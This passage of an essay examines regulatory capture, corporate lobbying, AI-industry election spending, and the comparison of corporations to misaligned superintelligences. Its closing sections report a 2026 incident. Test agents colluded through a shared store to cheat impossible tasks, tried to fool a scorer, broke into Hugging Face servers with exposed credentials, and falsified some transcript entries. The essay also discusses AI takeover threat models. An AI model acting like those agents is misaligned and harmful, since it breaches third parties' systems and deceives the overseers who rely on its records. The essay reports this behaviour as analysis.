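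The 1995 OxyContin label meets only part of this test. Its untested claim about abuse served Purdue rather than the public, but the claim's author is unknown, so nobody can show that Purdue caused this departure from the public interest.

The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking for it in the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This standard can help detect capture when an agency neglects its legal duties, but not when Congress is captured. It would treat the 2016 law that made it harder for the DEA to suspend opioid distributors as being in the public interest because Congress passed it.

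Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when regulation still does more good than having none, and strong when the public would be better off without the regulation. Weak capture calls for repairs, such as the limits Congress put on Boeing's power to certify its own aircraft, rather than abolishing the agency.

Most earlier research does not meet this standard. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), Carpenter wrote that several generations of studies had shown only that official decisions were partly associated with what industries wanted.

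### Political connections and undetected fraud

*Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Yu and Yu, 2011) compared lobbying records from 1998 to 2004 with large frauds that came to light in the same years, using fraud data from Dyck, Morse and Zingales. Companies that lobbied hid their frauds 117 days longer than companies that did not, and regulators were 38% less likely to detect their frauds. Fraudulent companies spent 77% more on lobbying than honest ones, and 29% more during their frauds than at other times.

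These are correlations. Companies that lobby tend to be large and complicated, and fraud may be harder to find in such companies whether or not they lobby. The rise in spending during a fraud is more suggestive, because it compares the same company at different times, but a company in trouble has other reasons to seek help from the government. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody found, so if lobbying helps companies escape detection permanently, Yu and Yu have understated its effect.

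Even if lobbying caused the whole difference, it would not change the deterrence condition much. At a discount rate of 8%, a delay of 117 days lowers the present value of a sanction by about 2.4%. Dyck and colleagues credited the SEC and industry regulators with exposing about a fifth of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves. Cutting that share by 38% would lower the overall chance of exposure by less than a tenth.

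Political connections may also affect what happens after a fraud comes to light. Maria Correia found in 2014 that companies with such connections were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid smaller penalties when they did. The advantage was larger for companies that contributed to politicians with strong ties to the SEC, as one would expect if the money bought influence. Sarah Fulmer and April Knill found lighter penalties for executives whose companies had made political contributions, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Do lobbying and campaign contributions help corporate fraudsters?* (2012). Frauds also last longer at companies with a former member of Congress on the board. None of these studies assigned connections at random, so politically connected companies may differ in other ways that affect how the SEC treats them.

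### What a dollar of lobbying buys

Estimates of the return on lobbying can look very high. The Huffington Post cites research estimating that companies gain $6 to $21 in tax benefits for every dollar they spend lobbying for targeted tax breaks. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) estimated a return of $220 per dollar for a 2004 law that let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate.

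The $220 figure is the tax that a group of lobbying companies saved, divided by what they spent on lobbying. But Congress gave the lower rate to every company with foreign profits, so a company that hadn't lobbied would have saved the same tax. The figure measures the return to the whole group only if Congress would not have passed the law without their lobbying. The $6 to $21 estimate has a related weakness, since companies with the most tax to save have the most reason to lobby.

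If another dollar of lobbying brought in $6, companies would keep increasing their lobbying until it didn't. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in the 1970s about campaign contributions, which were tiny beside the value of the policies they supposedly bought. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder answered in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (2003) that contributions mostly don't buy policy. Only one in four earlier studies supported the idea that donors buy legislators' votes. They found little relationship between money and votes when they controlled for fixed differences between legislators and between their districts. For example, a senator from an oil state will get money from oil companies but would probably vote their way without it.

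This is good evidence about recorded votes, but companies may have more influence over less visible decisions, such as the wording of a clause or whether an agency drops a case. Contributions also differ from lobbying, which supplies busy officials with information and draft text.

### Officials who leave for private firms

Moves like Curtis Wright's from the FDA to Purdue make people suspect that regulators go easy on companies they hope to join. But a government lawyer might also impress future employers by pursuing companies aggressively, because firms that defend companies want people who know how to build a case.

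deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), whose paper came out in a journal the next year, tested these two possibilities on 336 SEC trial lawyers and 284 civil cases over false accounts from 1990 to 2007. They judged toughness by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC sued the chief executive. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had mostly been tougher than their colleagues, though there was some evidence of leniency too.

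The result doesn't prove that the prospect of a private job made lawyers tougher, because law firms may hire the best ones. It also covers only cases that the SEC filed, and an official who wanted to please a future employer could do so less conspicuously by never opening a case. A critic of the revolving door told The New York Times that he didn't dispute the findings but doubted that any single study could track all of the revolving door's effects.

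### Rules that passed despite the industry

In 2000 SEC chairman Arthur Levitt tried to stop auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited. The audit firms lobbied Congress, and Levitt settled for a much weaker rule. Two years later, after Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed, Congress strictly limited this consulting in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Only three members of Congress voted against the final bill.

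The audit firms were well organized in both years, but in 2002 millions of voters had heard of Enron. The 1962 drug law also followed a scandal, over thalidomide. Stigler's theory therefore seems to hold best for rules that few voters notice. It is much less reliable after a disaster, although laws passed then come too late to help the people already hurt.

### When the government stops enforcing a law

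A government can also free companies from a law without changing it. On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bars companies operating in the United States from bribing foreign officials. *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law* (Weiss, 2025) reports that the stated reason was harm to "American economic competitiveness". A company barred from paying bribes can lose contracts to foreign rivals that pay them. But the act also covers many foreign companies that do business in the United States, and most of the largest settlements under it have been with foreign companies such as Siemens and Airbus. Enforcing it can therefore also help American companies.

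Bribery remained illegal during the pause, as the law firm Arnold & Porter reminded clients in *President Trump Presses Pause on FCPA Enforcement* (2025). The pause made a sanction less likely, but prosecutors normally have five years to bring a charge, so a company that paid a bribe in 2025 might still be charged under a new administration in 2029.

The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June 2025 under narrower guidelines, which gave priority to bribery that helped drug cartels, harmed identifiable American competitors or threatened national security. In *A Year Later* (2026), Richard Nephew concluded that the pause, staffing cuts and reversed sanctions had weakened American anti-corruption enforcement. Cases have continued, including old ones. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) describes the guilty plea of a former sales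 manager at BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company that had settled its own part of the case in 2012. In November the department brought its first case under a 2023 law against foreign officials who demand bribes, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). Kozlov's *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2026) reports that European governments have meanwhile shown more commitment to fighting bribery without American help.

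If statutes define the public interest, the pause departed from it. But there is little evidence that companies caused the pause, and Trump had called the act a "horrible law" in 2012, years before he held office. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is probably not capture. The pause still reduced deterrence, and it did not require a vote in Congress.

### AI companies and legislation

Technology companies suffered their clearest defeat in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House had put into Trump's tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls the ban the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Before the vote, Republican senators Marsha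 Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws, but the deal collapsed.

The governors and attorneys general who opposed the ban were few and well organized, unlike the scattered public in Stigler's theory, and the ban would have taken power from their own states.

The companies did better in New York. In June 2025 the state's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which required developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with a near copy of SB 53, a weaker California law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Lobbyists had argued that the industry needed the same rules in every state. City & State's *Hochul signs watered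 down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes how legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in. Hochul signed the bill that December, with the maximum fines cut to $1 million and $3 million. She signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

New York is the best evidence so far that AI lobbying works, because lobbyists asked for a particular change and largely got it. It is not proof, because the governor could have wanted uniform rules for her own reasons. Following one standard instead of two also saves companies money without necessarily making them less safe, and the industry would have preferred no law at all.

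Members of Congress who want to override state AI laws seem to have to concede more than they did in 2025. The 2025 ban offered the states' supporters almost nothing. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed an override of only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would have paired an override with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither draft became law before the November elections.

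### AI money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs are political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors.

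A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February. Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic does not let the nonprofit spend this money on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself.

The split doesn't fit the usual picture of an industry united against regulation. Anthropic's motives may still be self-interested, since Stigler expected some companies to seek regulation that would burden their rivals. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. SB 53 gives his charge little support, because its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, not to the small companies that such a strategy would aim to keep out.

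AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and did not share Leading the Future's views.

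Both networks then became more cautious. A few days before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in that election. The largest such sum, $4.8 million, supported a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

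The networks' win rates are weak evidence of their influence, because a group can get a high win rate by backing favorites. CNBC reported during the primaries that Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, 25 of whom had already won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows the effect of backing favorites in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI networks modeled themselves. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

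The losses alone don't prove that the money was useless either. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and a Republican who lost by five points might have lost by seven without the advertising.

Election spending could also influence lawmakers without changing any election result. White attributes much of the cryptocurrency groups' leverage to lawmakers' fear of their money. A legislator who has seen $8 million of election spending in New York may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and no record would show it. This is one possible answer to Tullock's puzzle, because a group doesn't have to spend the money it threatens to spend if the threat works. But lawmakers have to believe the threat, and the cryptocurrency and AI industries both lost their most expensive general election contests in 2026.

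The sums are still small compared with what is at stake. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. The AI super PACs had spent about one dollar for every $32,000 of that loss. If even a hundredth of the fall came from investors expecting stricter AI laws, the industry had reason to spend hundreds of times more, provided spending could reliably buy the Congress it wanted.

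## The argument that corporations are already misaligned superintelligences

Some writers argue that large corporations are already misaligned superintelligences, and that the world therefore has centuries of experience with them. A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. On this view, a large corporation counts as one because it can do things no individual could, and it is misaligned when its pursuit of profit conflicts with what the people affected want.

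Writers have drawn very different conclusions from the comparison. Ted Chiang and Charles Stross see corporations as the danger that deserves attention now. Benjamin Kuipers wanted society to work out what duties such artificial agents have. Katja Grace used the comparison to look for a gap in the argument that AI could destroy humanity. Her version depends most directly on how well people have controlled corporations.

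### Corporations as the real danger

Elon Musk once described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilization to turn the whole Earth into strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Chiang (2017) replied that technologists find this plausible because their own companies already try to grow without limit and destroy their competitors. He argued that the strawberry AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. Corporations lack it too, he wrote, because markets don't reward the people in charge for using their own insight. Regulation is supposed to make up for this, but he thought the internet was almost unregulated.

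Chiang also concluded that the fear of superintelligent AI reflects technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue, and not necessarily a real threat. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) accepts that corporations and future AIs may resemble each other, since both are nonhuman optimizers. But this doesn't show that the fear of AI is absurd, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars doesn't show that fusion power is impossible. Some readers defended Chiang by saying that his real subject was capitalism. His criticism of companies could be right even if AI is dangerous, but he needs an argument about AI to dismiss the danger, and he offers little.

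His point about insight also weakens his own argument. DuPont's managers knew that C8 was toxic to animals and had reached local tap water, but they still more than doubled production. An AI could likewise understand that people don't want a planet of strawberry fields without having any reason to care.

Another science fiction writer, Charles Stross (2017), called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Every company has to bring in revenue or it fails, so companies with very different products all pursue money. AI researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and power, and impossible to reach after being shut down.

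Stross credited regulation with some successes, such as seat belts and crumple zones in cars. But he thought it often fails, because industries capture their regulators or because technology changes faster than the rules. For example, the European Union's rule on cookie notices arrived in 2011, when websites could already track visitors without cookies. Although Stross doubted that humanlike AI was coming soon, he expected law to do even worse against true AIs, because they would change too fast for it.

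### Duties for artificial agents

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, Kuipers (2012) considered the risk of a robot takeover very small but argued that people already share the world with artificial agents. A standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, and a corporation does both. A corporation can also be a separate agent from even its most powerful member. Apple, for example, got rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers put governments, churches and unions in the same category.

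Kuipers was most interested in duties that the law does not enforce. Shame and guilt lead many people to behave decently even when they could legally do otherwise, but a corporation can't feel either. It may treat a fine as a cost of doing business, or lobby to change the law. He did not think this was inevitable. American law lets directors consider workers, neighbors and the environment if they can justify it as being in shareholders' long-term interests, and he hoped corporations could learn to draw on the consciences of the people inside them.

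Kuipers also imagined a fully automated financial company with no humans, not even shareholders. His remedy would fail there because the company would have no human conscience to draw on.

The economist Glen Weyl has made a more favorable comparison. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) reports his view that religions, governments and corporations display superintelligence because they let large communities achieve goals that individuals could not. He gave the example of Japanese factories after the Second World War, where managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process so that they could improve their own part of it. This example illustrates what organizations can do but doesn't address whether their goals are good for everyone else.

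### Grace's argument

Grace did not conclude that corporations are about to destroy humanity. She took the standard argument about AI and replaced "AI system" with "corporation" throughout:

| Step | Superhuman AI | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues goals | Systems that pursue goals are useful, so people will build them | Pursuing goals is profitable, so corporations do it |
| Its goals are bad for people | Nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals, and slightly wrong ones could be disastrous | Nobody knows how to do this for a corporation either, and one that seeks only revenue may eventually harm society |
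| It gets its way | An AI more intelligent than people could destroy them quickly or gradually take most of the power | A corporation more capable than any person could do the same |

The argument for AI catastrophe, applied to corporations, predicts a catastrophe that has not happened. Corporations do cause harm and seek power, but people don't usually expect them to end human civilization. If the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about corporations, it must contain a mistake or leave something out.

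Grace suggested that corporations may be safe because they are made of humans, are not smart enough, or are not coherent enough, meaning that they don't pursue one consistent goal. If so, the argument about AI is incomplete, and anyone making it has to mention these features and show that AI will lack them.

She acknowledged that a couple of parts of the argument do not apply to corporations, but thought they were not essential. One of them may matter more than she allowed. Developers train an AI on examples, and it can end up with goals that nobody chose or noticed. A corporation's goals are easier to find out because its managers have to discuss them with each other. For example, courts learned what the tobacco companies wanted by reading their memos.

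### Whether corporations are smart enough

A corporation outperforms individuals mainly on work that it can divide. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could, because specialists can work on the wings, controls and cabin at the same time. Chess is hard to divide this way, because each move depends on a single judgment about the whole board. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. A company that needed to win at chess could hire the best player in the world, but adding a hundred good players would not help much.

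Setting strategy is often more like chess than like designing an airliner. A company can ask many people for ideas and choose the best one, but the benefit of asking each additional person shrinks quickly. Suppose each person offers one idea, and the quality of the ideas is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of 10 ideas will average about 131, and the best of 1,000 about 165. Asking all eight billion people on Earth would raise the average only to about 228.

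Even these figures are too generous, because they depend on people thinking independently and on somebody recognizing the best idea. Colleagues tend to have similar ideas, and they may not recognize the best one. In 2016 the computer program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators first took for a mistake, but it helped win the game. If a member of a human team had suggested that move, the others would probably have rejected it.

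Groups still have intelligence of their own. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 2010 experiment in which groups worked on visual puzzles, negotiations, checkers and other tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, so groups seem to have some general ability as well as particular skills.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster, a collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds, and a quality superintelligence thinks better than any human can. AISafety.info explains that corporations come closest to the collective kind. They fall short on speed because people can't write an operating system in a minute, however many work together. They also fall short on quality, since ten thousand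 average physicists would probably have failed to match Einstein in inventing general relativity.

Corporations do not qualify even as "collective superintelligences" in Bostrom's sense. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, the term requires performance that "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". No existing company can meet that standard, because existing companies are themselves current cognitive systems. People who call corporations superintelligent usually mean only that a corporation can do more than one person can.

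Corporations are also slow. They can do a great deal of work in parallel, but each decision has to wait for people to read, meet and agree. This has helped governments keep up with them. OSHA cut the exposure limit for vinyl chloride 14 months after Goodrich reported the workers' deaths. An AI that thought 50 times as fast as people could do 58 years' worth of thinking in that time.

A corporation also can't do much to improve how it thinks. It can reorganize its departments or hire better managers, but it can't redesign their brains. An AI might be able to rewrite its own program. It could also run more copies of itself, whereas a company has to find and train new employees and get them to cooperate.

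These differences answer part of Grace's challenge, and defenders of the standard argument have restated it to account for them. In their version, the danger comes from people continuing to build more capable systems until some could overpower humanity as a whole, rather than from AI that is slightly smarter than a person. Corporations have no comparable way to keep growing more capable, because each employs only a small share of humanity and larger organizations are harder to coordinate.

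The restated argument no longer implies that corporations will destroy humanity, but it depends on more assumptions about AI. It assumes that AI will keep improving until it can overpower humanity, and that people will fail to learn how to control it along the way. Governments have mostly learned to control companies by correcting failures after they caused harm. That method could fail with AI if systems behave well until they are too powerful to correct, or if people lose control so gradually that they never notice a failure to fix.

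### The people inside a corporation

Even a ruthless corporation consists of people who need food, air and a functioning society. Philosophers often illustrate the danger of AI with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. A tobacco company's directors might accept the deaths of millions of customers, but they would hardly approve a plan that killed everyone, including themselves and their families. A corporation's goals can therefore conflict with the public's without being completely alien.

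The human interests of the people who run corporations protect the public only from harms that those people recognize and expect to share. Executives sold leaded gasoline for decades, even though their own children breathed the same air as everyone else's, because they did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the exhaust was dangerous. Those interests are still a good explanation of why no company has deliberately set out to destroy humanity, but a weaker explanation of why none has done so by accident.

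People inside a corporation also have interests that differ from the company's. If an executive had a rival's chief executive assassinated, the company might gain a great deal, but the executive would risk prison. Because the law can punish people as well as companies, it can make employees refuse to do things that would profit the company. An AI has no career or family to protect, and if it can copy itself, shutting down one copy may not deter the others.

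### Whether corporations are coherent enough

These personal interests also make corporations less coherent. Departments compete, managers avoid work or protect their positions, and outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a company follows. If a corporation does not consistently maximize profit, the profit motive is a poor guide to how serious its misconduct will be.

But incoherence can also cause misconduct. Executives have committed frauds for personal gain that were bad bets for their shareholders. A company that consistently pursued long-term profit would have avoided some of those frauds, though it might have fought harder to keep selling a profitable but poisonous product.

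AI systems may be incoherent too. Grace described one that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It makes forecasts and plans, but it does not look for extraordinary ways to control the world, because its designers didn't build that behavior into it. If most AI systems turn out like this, they will resemble corporations in their incoherence, and her comparison will be reassuring.

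The main objection is that people will want AI to achieve things nobody has managed before, such as curing every disease. To succeed, a system would have to find methods that people had not thought of, whether or not it was perfectly consistent. Many of those methods could involve gathering resources or manipulating people. But scientists also find new methods, and most of them don't try to seize power. The objection therefore shows that a useful AI could be dangerous without being a perfect maximizer, but not that it would be.

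### Differences that make AI easier to control

Some differences between corporations and AI favor the people trying to control AI. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of an online exchange, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that societies already use laws to correct the goals of superhuman entities, namely corporations and governments. He expected AI to be easier to correct because engineers can change a machine's goals directly, whereas laws can only reward or punish people.

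Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, was less confident. Fossil fuel companies damage things that don't count towards their profits, such as the atmosphere. He said that unless the polluter is too powerful, governments can tax pollution, because it is fairly easy to measure. Manipulation of what people believe and want is much harder to measure, and so harder to tax or fine.

LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook. LeCun pointed out that the company had stopped designing its service to maximize clicks, which he took as evidence that people can correct a bad goal. Russell answered that Facebook had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right about what happened. Facebook's engineers could change the goal because the software had no means of resisting them, and LeCun's optimism depends on this remaining true of more capable systems. Yoshua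 Bengio, who mostly sought common ground between the two, thought that future AI might be able to prevent people from correcting its goals.

AI systems may also lack legal advantages that helped corporations become powerful. A corporation can own property, sue and spend money on politics. Grace notes that people may not give AI systems property, wages or votes, in which case the income from the systems' work will go to their owners. Lacking these rights would slow an AI that tried to gain power openly, but it would do less to stop one that persuaded people or acted through an owner.

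### Governments as the better comparison

Some critics object that Grace chose the wrong kind of organization. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any corporation. If the most capable AIs pose the greatest danger, they should be compared with the most capable human organizations.

Governments have a much worse record than corporations. They have started wars, killed large numbers of their own citizens and built enough nuclear weapons to devastate the world. They have come close to using those weapons several times. LeCun himself said that the occasional failure to control corporations and governments was a more immediate existential threat than AI.

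The objection also suggests a different explanation for why corporations have been fairly safe. They may have stayed under control mainly because governments were more powerful than they were. No company has its own nuclear arsenal, for example, partly because no major government would allow it. This constraint would not apply to an AI more powerful than any government.

The record of governments doesn't fully confirm the standard argument either. No government has ruled the whole world, and the most destructive ones have all met resistance from other governments or their own people. This record makes Grace's comparison much less reassuring, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is the normal result of creating a powerful agent with bad goals.

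Human survival so far is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if an organization had destroyed the world, nobody would be left to notice. Near misses are more informative. Governments have had several with nuclear weapons, but it is hard to name a time a corporation came close to ending civilization.

### AI only slightly more capable than a corporation

Grace defines superhuman AI as somewhat more capable than the most capable human. A single system like that would be much weaker than a large corporation. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. The replies about vastly superhuman AI do not show that governments would be helpless against one system slightly smarter than von Neumann.

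An AI's owner could run many copies of it. If 100,000 copies each worked ten times as fast as a person, they could do as much work as a million people, about ten times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. They would also share their training and much of their knowledge from the start. Speed and copying do not require intelligence far beyond the human level, so AIs could escape some of a corporation's limits long before one could outthink all of humanity.

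The danger from such a group depends heavily on whether its members would cooperate against people. Modern weapons make a soldier far more powerful than his ancestors, but no soldier can take over a country alone. He has to persuade others to join him, and many coups fail because the plotters can't coordinate or trust each other. Copies of one AI might coordinate and trust each other more easily because they have the same goals, or they might report each other if developers trained them to.

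Grace expects incentives to restrain fewer kinds of agents as the agents become more capable. Most people with bad intentions behave acceptably because misbehaving would not benefit them, and the same would be true of some AIs whose goals differ from people's. Nobody knows how quickly this protection weakens as capability rises from that of a single expert to that of a large corporation, or how much of it would remain beyond that level.

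Kuipers's imaginary company without humans is a useful test of that middle range. It could have the same goals as an ordinary corporation and similar abilities. A court could still fine it or seize its property. But no employee could copy its files, as Merrell Williams copied Brown & Williamson's while working at its law firm, and nobody inside would refuse an order for fear of prison.

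## What carries over from firms to AI systems

The record of corporate misconduct bears on two predictions about AI. The first is that law can restrain the companies that build it. These companies have managers, shareholders and bank accounts, so the evidence about tobacco firms and drug makers applies to them fairly directly. The second is that law can restrain AI systems that act on their own, as Kuipers's company without humans would. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into another company's servers without anyone telling them to. The resulting lawsuit tests the first prediction, and the details of the incident are some of the best evidence on the second.

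### The July break-in

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by having each agent exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data as proof. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

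Within hours the agents could produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they began looking for ways to fool it. On July 10 an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, exposed on the internet. The agents wanted data from the platform that would show how the scorer worked, and by the next afternoon they were running their own code on its servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been using the message board for at least four hours. The attack was pointless, because the scorer never checked the transcripts. The agents' written reasoning shows that they also recognized it as unethical and outside their task.

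METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove confidential details. They had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that often made mistakes. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but it acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in. This conflict of interest gives METR a reason to understate what went wrong, so its most damaging findings are probably sound. Gujarat's auditors had a stronger conflict of interest when factories chose and paid them.

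### What the plaintiffs must prove

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws, one of which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To win on deception, the state must show that OpenAI's assurances about secure testing were likely to mislead the public, but doesn't have to show that anyone lost money by believing them.

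The other law covers public nuisances, which are substantial and unreasonable interferences with a right the public shares. This claim looks harder to win. Hugging Face found that the intruders reached only five customer datasets, so the state has to show that OpenAI's testing endangers computer users in general. The state cites similar attacks by OpenAI's agents on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. Nuisance law does spare the state from having to trace each injury to its source, a requirement that defeated the victims of leaded gasoline. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against makers of lead paint without proof of whose paint was in any particular house.

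Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he argues, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without their usual safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That reply may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also makes the attack harder to describe as a surprise.

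Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, probably too little to deter OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits and change how it tests its models, and those orders could matter more than the penalties.

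Four days earlier, four nonprofits had asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They are suing under the same unfair competition law, but private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The California Supreme Court eased that test in 2023 by letting an organization count staff time spent fighting the practice as such a loss.

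The nonprofits must then show that the companies' work is unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the nonprofits object to, including using AI to improve AI and trying to build superintelligence. The companies' own executives have warned of catastrophe, which is strong evidence that they know of the risk. But Congress has not forbidden any of this work. The D.C. Circuit let the EPA limit leaded gasoline before anyone had proved harm because a law directed the agency to act on danger. The nonprofits are asking a judge to impose limits before harm is proved without such a law, and he may well answer that legislators should decide.

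Injury suits over chatbots look more like traditional product cases. A plaintiff has to show that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this was a substantial cause of the injury. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, sued its maker, Character Technologies, in 2024. A federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury considered what caused his death. Families in such cases have one advantage over Purdue's victims, because the saved conversations show exactly which product the person used and what the chatbot wrote. They still have to prove that the person would not have harmed himself anyway.

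States can avoid that question by suing over deception. In October 2026 eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of concealing ChatGPT's risks (Nagle 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety*). Private plaintiffs brought five more cases at about the same time, and many of the states' claims resemble ones that Meta settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

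Legal action has come faster against AI companies than it did against tobacco companies. Mississippi sued the cigarette makers 44 years after the first large studies of lung cancer, while California sued OpenAI four months after the break-in. But filing a suit does not by itself restrain a company, and the tobacco companies won in court for decades. AI companies also have the money to fight long cases and to lobby for weaker laws.

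### Legal tools that depended on people

Whistleblowers could expose corporate frauds because they worked inside the company but didn't share all of its interests. OpenAI's agents also had inside access, but they were seldom independent. At least one judged the attack malicious and didn't take part, but OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so no agent's warning had reached it by then. Developers might train agents to report each other, and an AI, unlike a human whistleblower, has no job to lose. But copies of one model may all make the same misjudgment.

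Seized documents were effective evidence against tobacco companies because executives had written down what they knew, and enough of the papers survived. AI agents can be easier to investigate than firms in this respect. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, a far more complete record than any company keeps of its managers' thoughts. But about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The falsifications METR found were small tests, and it could not rule out that it had missed better falsifications. The developer also controls the records. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

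Even an honest transcript may not show why an agent was willing to break the rules. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out which training produced the behavior and whether the developer's fix would remove it.

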